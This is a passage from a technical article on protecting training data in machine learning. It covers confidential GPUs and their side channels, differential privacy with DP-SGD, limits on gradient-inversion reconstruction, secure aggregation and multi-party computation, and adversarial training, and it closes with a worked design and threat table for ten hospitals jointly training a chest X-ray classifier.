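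Training can involve far larger transfers. With Adam, a common optimiser, each weight typically needs about 16 bytes for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's records. A model with eight billion weights would need 128 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100. If the trainer keeps the optimiser's records in main memory, each step sends 16 GB of gradients from the GPU to the CPU and 16 GB of new weights back, and the two processors would have to encrypt and decrypt all 32 GB. LoRA training avoids most of this because only the small additional tables have gradients to send.

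Using several GPUs reduces the need for main memory but creates a security problem on the H100. Usually, each GPU processes part of the batch, and the GPUs then add up their gradients over NVLink, where the gradients travel unencrypted. Anyone who could record this traffic would obtain the parameter gradients and could use them for gradient inversion.

Meta, which uses the system for inference, argues that NVLink traffic is difficult to record because of the link's speed and a lack of commercial recording equipment. That describes the present risk fairly, but the estimated cost of recording server memory fell from $170,000 to under $1,000 once researchers tried to do it cheaply. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs support NVLink encryption, so they are a better choice for training across several GPUs.

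### Side channels on confidential GPUs

Encrypting the PCIe link hides the contents of transfers but not their size or timing. If a model sends more data to the GPU for some inputs than for others, the host may be able to tell those inputs apart. Meta addresses a similar leak between its servers by hiding traffic sizes that could reveal a classifier's output. A training program can reduce the risk by using equal-sized batches and padding shorter texts to a fixed length.

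Locking the performance counters removes an obvious source of information, but operators still need to monitor their machines. Meta's virtual machines report GPU utilisation, memory use, temperature and power draw to systems outside the TEE, at intervals that Meta considers safe. Infrequent averages are unlikely to reveal individual weights, since BarraCUDA needed up to millions of detailed electromagnetic recordings to recover them from much smaller GPUs. The averages could still show how much work a model did, which might depend on the input for a mixture-of-experts or early-exit model.

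A GPU in confidential mode still emits electromagnetic radiation, but the BarraCUDA results do not show whether an attacker could exploit this on an H100. An evaluator could run the fixed-versus-random test on a confidential GPU, using both the monitoring data that leave the TEE and the sizes and times of PCIe transfers. The virtual machine needs its own tests because it prepares the training batches and the host can still see its page accesses while the GPU computes the gradients.

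## Adding protections that do not depend on the enclave

A leaking enclave exposes whatever it is processing. Designers can limit the damage by sending it values that are already noisy, masked or encrypted. They can also train the model so that seeing the input gradient is less useful to an attacker crafting adversarial examples.

### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of a computation. Let M be a training algorithm that uses random noise, and let D and D′ be data sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set Z of possible results,

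Pr[M(D) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ Z] + δ

A small ε means the same model would have been almost as likely without the record. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is 1, but nearly 3,000 when ε is 8. The allowance δ is usually less than one divided by the number of records.

The standard training method, DP-SGD, has three steps:

1. Compute each example's gradient separately, and shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C. This is called clipping.
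2. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every entry. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
3. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights as usual.

In the earlier example of a fully connected layer, the input (3, −1) produced the weight gradient (0.6, −0.2) and the bias gradient 0.2. These three numbers form a vector of length 0.66, so limiting the length to 0.33 halves each of them. The table shows the result an attacker gets by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, for one possible draw of the noise.

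| Treatment | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.2 | (3, −1) |
| Clipping only | (0.30, −0.10) | 0.10 | (3, −1) |
| Clipping, σ = 0.01 | (0.302, −0.1035) | 0.0985 | (3.07, −1.05) |
| Clipping, σ = 1 | (0.50, −0.45) | −0.05 | (−10, 9) |

Clipping alone hides nothing here, because it shrinks both parts of the quotient by the same factor. Strong noise ruins the quotient, especially when it pushes the bias gradient close to zero. But a real layer has many neurons, and Bouros and Liavas reduce the effect of the noise by giving more weight to those with large bias gradients.

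The model can still learn because DP-SGD adds the noise once per batch. In a batch of 1,000 examples, noise of 0.33 on the summed gradient becomes 0.00033 on the average.

Each training step spends some privacy. If every record takes part in every step, each step adds 1/(2σ²) to a running total ρ, and

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With σ = 20 and δ = 1/100,000, one step gives an ε of 0.24, and 100 steps give 2.5 rather than the 24 you would get by adding them up. Random batches reduce ε further because most steps don't use any given record. Trial runs to choose the training settings also add to the privacy loss, although researchers commonly leave them out of the total.

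### How much noise prevents reconstruction

An attacker needs far more information to rebuild an image than to tell whether it was in the training data. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) considers an attacker who knows every training record except one. If that record consists of d independent numbers from a normal distribution, the attacker's squared error is at least e^(−2ρ/d) times the squared error of always guessing the average.

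An ε of 8 with δ = 1/100,000 corresponds to a ρ of about 1.05. For the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, the minimum relative error is then 0.999, so the attacker learns almost nothing about the image as a whole. For a record with a single number, the minimum is only 0.12. Real images vary in fewer ways than they have pixels, and Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that the minimum error depends on this smaller number of dimensions. A budget that prevents an attacker from reconstructing an X-ray may therefore fail to hide an individual fact about the patient.

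In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (2026) calculated limits on how accurately an attacker can reconstruct real photographs, even if the attacker sees the model after every training step. For a set of face photographs and an ε of 16, the average error of any attack was at least 51% of the error of the best guess made without the model. The classifier was 96.1% accurate, about one percentage point less than one trained without privacy protection. Because the limit applies to the average, an attack can reconstruct some people's photographs more accurately.

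Some attacks still work when weaker noise is added. Bouros and Liavas could still recover some recognisable images from VGG-16 when the noise had about 32 times the power of the clipped gradient. The noise multiplier was only 0.0026, but the total power was high because small noise in each entry adds up over a large model. By the formula above, one step with this multiplier would add about 76,000 to ρ, so the attack did not overcome a meaningful privacy guarantee.

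Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, measured accuracy and reconstruction. The similarity scores in the table are for CI-Net, an attack that uses a generative network. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is identical to the original.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 similarity | Chest X-ray accuracy | Chest X-ray similarity |
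|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.99 | 91.2% | 0.95 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.94 | 85.2% | 0.80 |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.29 | 85.0% | 0.18 |
| NODE | 90.3% | 0.24 | 89.8% | 0.29 |

The weaker noise reduced accuracy by 4–6 percentage points and barely hindered the attack. Gradients shrink as training proceeds while the noise stays the same size, so the noise eventually overwhelms them. Ren and Zhang's NODE scales the noise to the gradient and adds it only at right angles to the gradient. Its privacy guarantee depends on no example's gradient being much larger than the average gradient. An unusual patient's gradient could be that large, and such patients are often the easiest to identify.

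Results are similar for LoRA fine-tuning. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), strong noise greatly reduced the quality of images reconstructed from vision Transformers, while mild noise or clipping reduced it much less.

### The cost in medical accuracy

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. Models often remained clinically acceptable when ε was about 10, but many lost substantial accuracy when ε was about 1, especially with small or varied data sets. Several studies also found that differential privacy widened the gaps in accuracy between groups of patients.

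A model's pretraining matters a great deal for the trade-off between privacy and utility. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained classifiers on 591,884 chest X-rays from five data sets. The table shows the average AUC.

| Starting point | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
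| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
| Labelled everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Unlabelled everyday photographs (DINOv3) | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Other chest X-rays, with DP-SGD | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Other chest X-rays, without DP-SGD | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |

The last row has the best results, but it leaves the patients in the earlier data set without a privacy guarantee.

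Some researchers accept a much larger ε if they only need to prevent reconstruction. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) found that even an ε of a billion or more stopped the practical attack it tested. But the theoretical risk of reconstruction at that level was 100%, and attacks have improved since. At an ε of 8, the theoretical risk for a set of 1.3 million scans was at most 0.04%, and the model's score fell only from 71.8% to 68.8%. With just 131 CT scans, the same ε reduced the overlap between predicted and actual tumours from 28.4% to 3.0%.

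### Who adds the noise

In federated learning, the server's enclave can add the noise once, to the sum of the updates. This gives the best accuracy, but the clients' gradients enter the enclave without noise, and a side channel may expose them. Kato and colleagues tested this with their attack on the positions of the largest gradient entries. A noise multiplier of 1.12 hardly affected the attack, which began to weaken only above 4, where the noise also made the model much less useful. Oblivious aggregation closes this leak, but not every other leak from the enclave.

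If each client adds enough noise to protect its own update, the server never receives a noise-free gradient, but the total noise is much larger than if the enclave adds it. When 100 clients each add noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of 10, instead of 1. Kato and colleagues consider this approach practical only for very small models or companies with a huge number of users, such as 10 million.

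Clients can also each add part of the noise. If each of the 100 clients adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 1, as in the enclave version. A single update then has little protection of its own, so the server must see only the sum. Clients that drop out or reveal their noise reduce the protection.

Clients should send every entry of the update, because noise added after top-k selection leaves the chosen positions visible. Noise does not protect against malware on the client that reads the gradient before the noise is added, however it is applied.

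### Secure aggregation

Pairwise masks, which cancel when the server adds up the updates, also work for more than two clients. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates 4, 9 and 2. A and B share the secret number 100, A and C share 30, and B and C share 50.

| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +100 +30 | 134 |
| B | 9 | −100 +50 | −41 |
| C | 2 | −30 −50 | −78 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 15 |

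Real protocols use integers modulo a large number, which makes each value a client sends look random. Clients must therefore round their gradients and noise. They must also all send values for the same positions, which rules out ordinary top-k selection.

The masks do not hide the sum. If each client computes one gradient on the same model, the sum is the gradient of one larger batch, and an attacker can try to invert it. If A and B tell the server their updates, the server can subtract them from the sum, 15, to get C's update.

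A dishonest server can also arrange a round to isolate C's gradient. It might send A and B a model in which every ReLU neuron in some layer is inactive. Their gradients for that layer's weights are then zero, so the sum for that layer contains only C's gradient. Clients can prevent this by comparing hashes of the models they received. They should also refuse rounds with too few participants and check one another's identities to guard against Sybil attacks.

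### Computing on encrypted or shared data

A server can add up the clients' updates without seeing them if they are homomorphically encrypted and someone else holds the decryption key. Training a whole model this way takes far more computation because it also requires multiplications and activation functions. *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware* cites a system that needs 2ⁿ encrypted operations to apply a non-linear function to an n-bit number, or 256 for eight bits.

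In secure multi-party computation, the data stay secret as long as the servers that hold the shares do not all collude. Each server can add its shares on its own, but multiplication requires random numbers prepared in advance. Suppose two servers hold shares of 7 and 3, as well as shares of the random numbers 5 and 2 and their product, 10. They reveal only the differences, 7 − 5 = 2 and 3 − 2 = 1. The product is then

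10 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 21

and each server can compute its share of the result. The main cost is communication. The two-server systems that Nawaz and colleagues compared sent more than 6 GB between cloud providers for one prediction by a 32-layer image model. An enclave-based system, by contrast, added less than 20% to the cost of an ordinary prediction.

A small enclave can reduce this cost by preparing random material without receiving the data. In Otak, the design by Nawaz and colleagues, trusted hardware generates the keys that the servers use to compute functions such as ReLU. Stolen keys could undermine the protection, so each provider divides key generation among TEEs from three manufacturers so that breaking one TEE does not reveal the keys. Otak cost 5.4 to 385 times less than earlier two-server systems and needed fewer than 1,300 lines of code inside the trusted hardware.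 It handles only predictions, and training would also require backpropagation.

### Adversarial training

None of these measures corrects a model's mistakes on altered images. Adversarial training does so by looking for the worst small change d to each training image and teaching the model to classify the altered image correctly:

minimise over W the average of max L(x + d, y), with no entry of d larger than a set limit

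In adversarial training, the trainer usually finds a perturbation d with projected gradient descent (PGD), then updates the model's weights on the perturbed image x + d. An attacker may still see the full input gradient, but attacks that follow it succeed less often because the model classifies more nearby images correctly.

A simple example shows why adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a faint pattern identifies every image correctly, but an attacker can erase or reverse it with a change too small to notice. A large shape identifies only 90% of images correctly, but small changes do not affect it. A model trained in the ordinary way relies on the pattern, so it classifies all unaltered images correctly but none under attack. An adversarially trained model relies on the shape and gets 90% right in both cases.

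In a widely used 2017 benchmark experiment by Madry and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from about 95% to 87%. The trained model still misclassified more than half of the images under attack by projected gradient descent (PGD). Training also takes longer, since seven PGD steps require seven extra passes through the network for each batch.

Adversarial training needs the input gradient, so a client using Pelta would have to run PGD inside the enclave.

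### A design for ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals with 100,000 patients want to train a shared chest X-ray classifier. They might later add a text model, for which inversion is also a real threat. In a test reported in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026), attackers reconstructed 31–44% of report sentences exactly from gradients.

The hospitals start from a model trained on other chest X-rays, preferably with DP-SGD. In each round, every hospital computes one gradient for each patient in a random batch, combining all of that patient's images before clipping. Otherwise, a patient with five scans could influence the model five times as much as a patient with one. The hospitals also need to match records, because someone treated at two hospitals could count twice.

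Each hospital then adds its share of the noise, masks its complete update and sends it to an enclave on a shared server. At four bytes per weight, each update would be about 200 MB for a model with 49.5 million weights, the size Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used.

The target is an ε of 8 with δ at one in a million. Each hospital adds enough noise that any eight together meet this target, so two can drop out or reveal their noise. When all ten take part, the total noise is about 12% larger than necessary. Their model's accuracy may be lower than in the X-ray study, which protected individual images rather than patients.

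| Threat | Main protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The server's operator reads one hospital's update | Pairwise masks | The noisy sum |
| The enclave leaks, or someone forges its attestation report | Masks and noise, which do not rely on the enclave | The noisy sum |
| The server sends one hospital a different model | Hospitals compare model hashes and require at least eight participants | Tampering that affects all hospitals equally; the noise still limits what it reveals |
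| Someone studies the finished model to identify patients | Noise | Whatever an ε of 8 permits, possibly including some membership information |
| Malware infects a hospital's training server | Access controls and a confidential virtual machine | The original images, if the malware gets past both |
| An attacker alters an X-ray to change the diagnosis | Adversarial training | Larger or different changes |
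| A hospital sends harmful updates | Tests of the combined model | Subtle tampering, since the masks prevent checks on single updates |

If the masks also failed, an attacker would see one hospital's update with only an eighth of the planned noise variance. For patients who took part in every step, the guarantee would weaken from an ε of 8 to about 27. The hospitals could add more noise to prepare for this, but the model would be less accurate.

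It would be wrong to claim that patient data cannot leak because the hospitals use a TEE. A sound claim would state the guarantee, its conditions and its limits:

> Training is differentially private for each patient, with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶, against anyone who sees every released model. This requires at least eight hospitals to add their noise correctly and keep it secret. Pairwise masks hide each hospital's update from the server unless all the other participating hospitals collude with it. Neither guarantee depends on the TEE. The TEE adds protection against the server's host software on the listed processors and firmware versions, but not against physical attacks. These guarantees do not cover malware inside a hospital or harmful updates. The accompanying test report gives the model's error rate under attackers who know all its weights, and the largest image changes tested.
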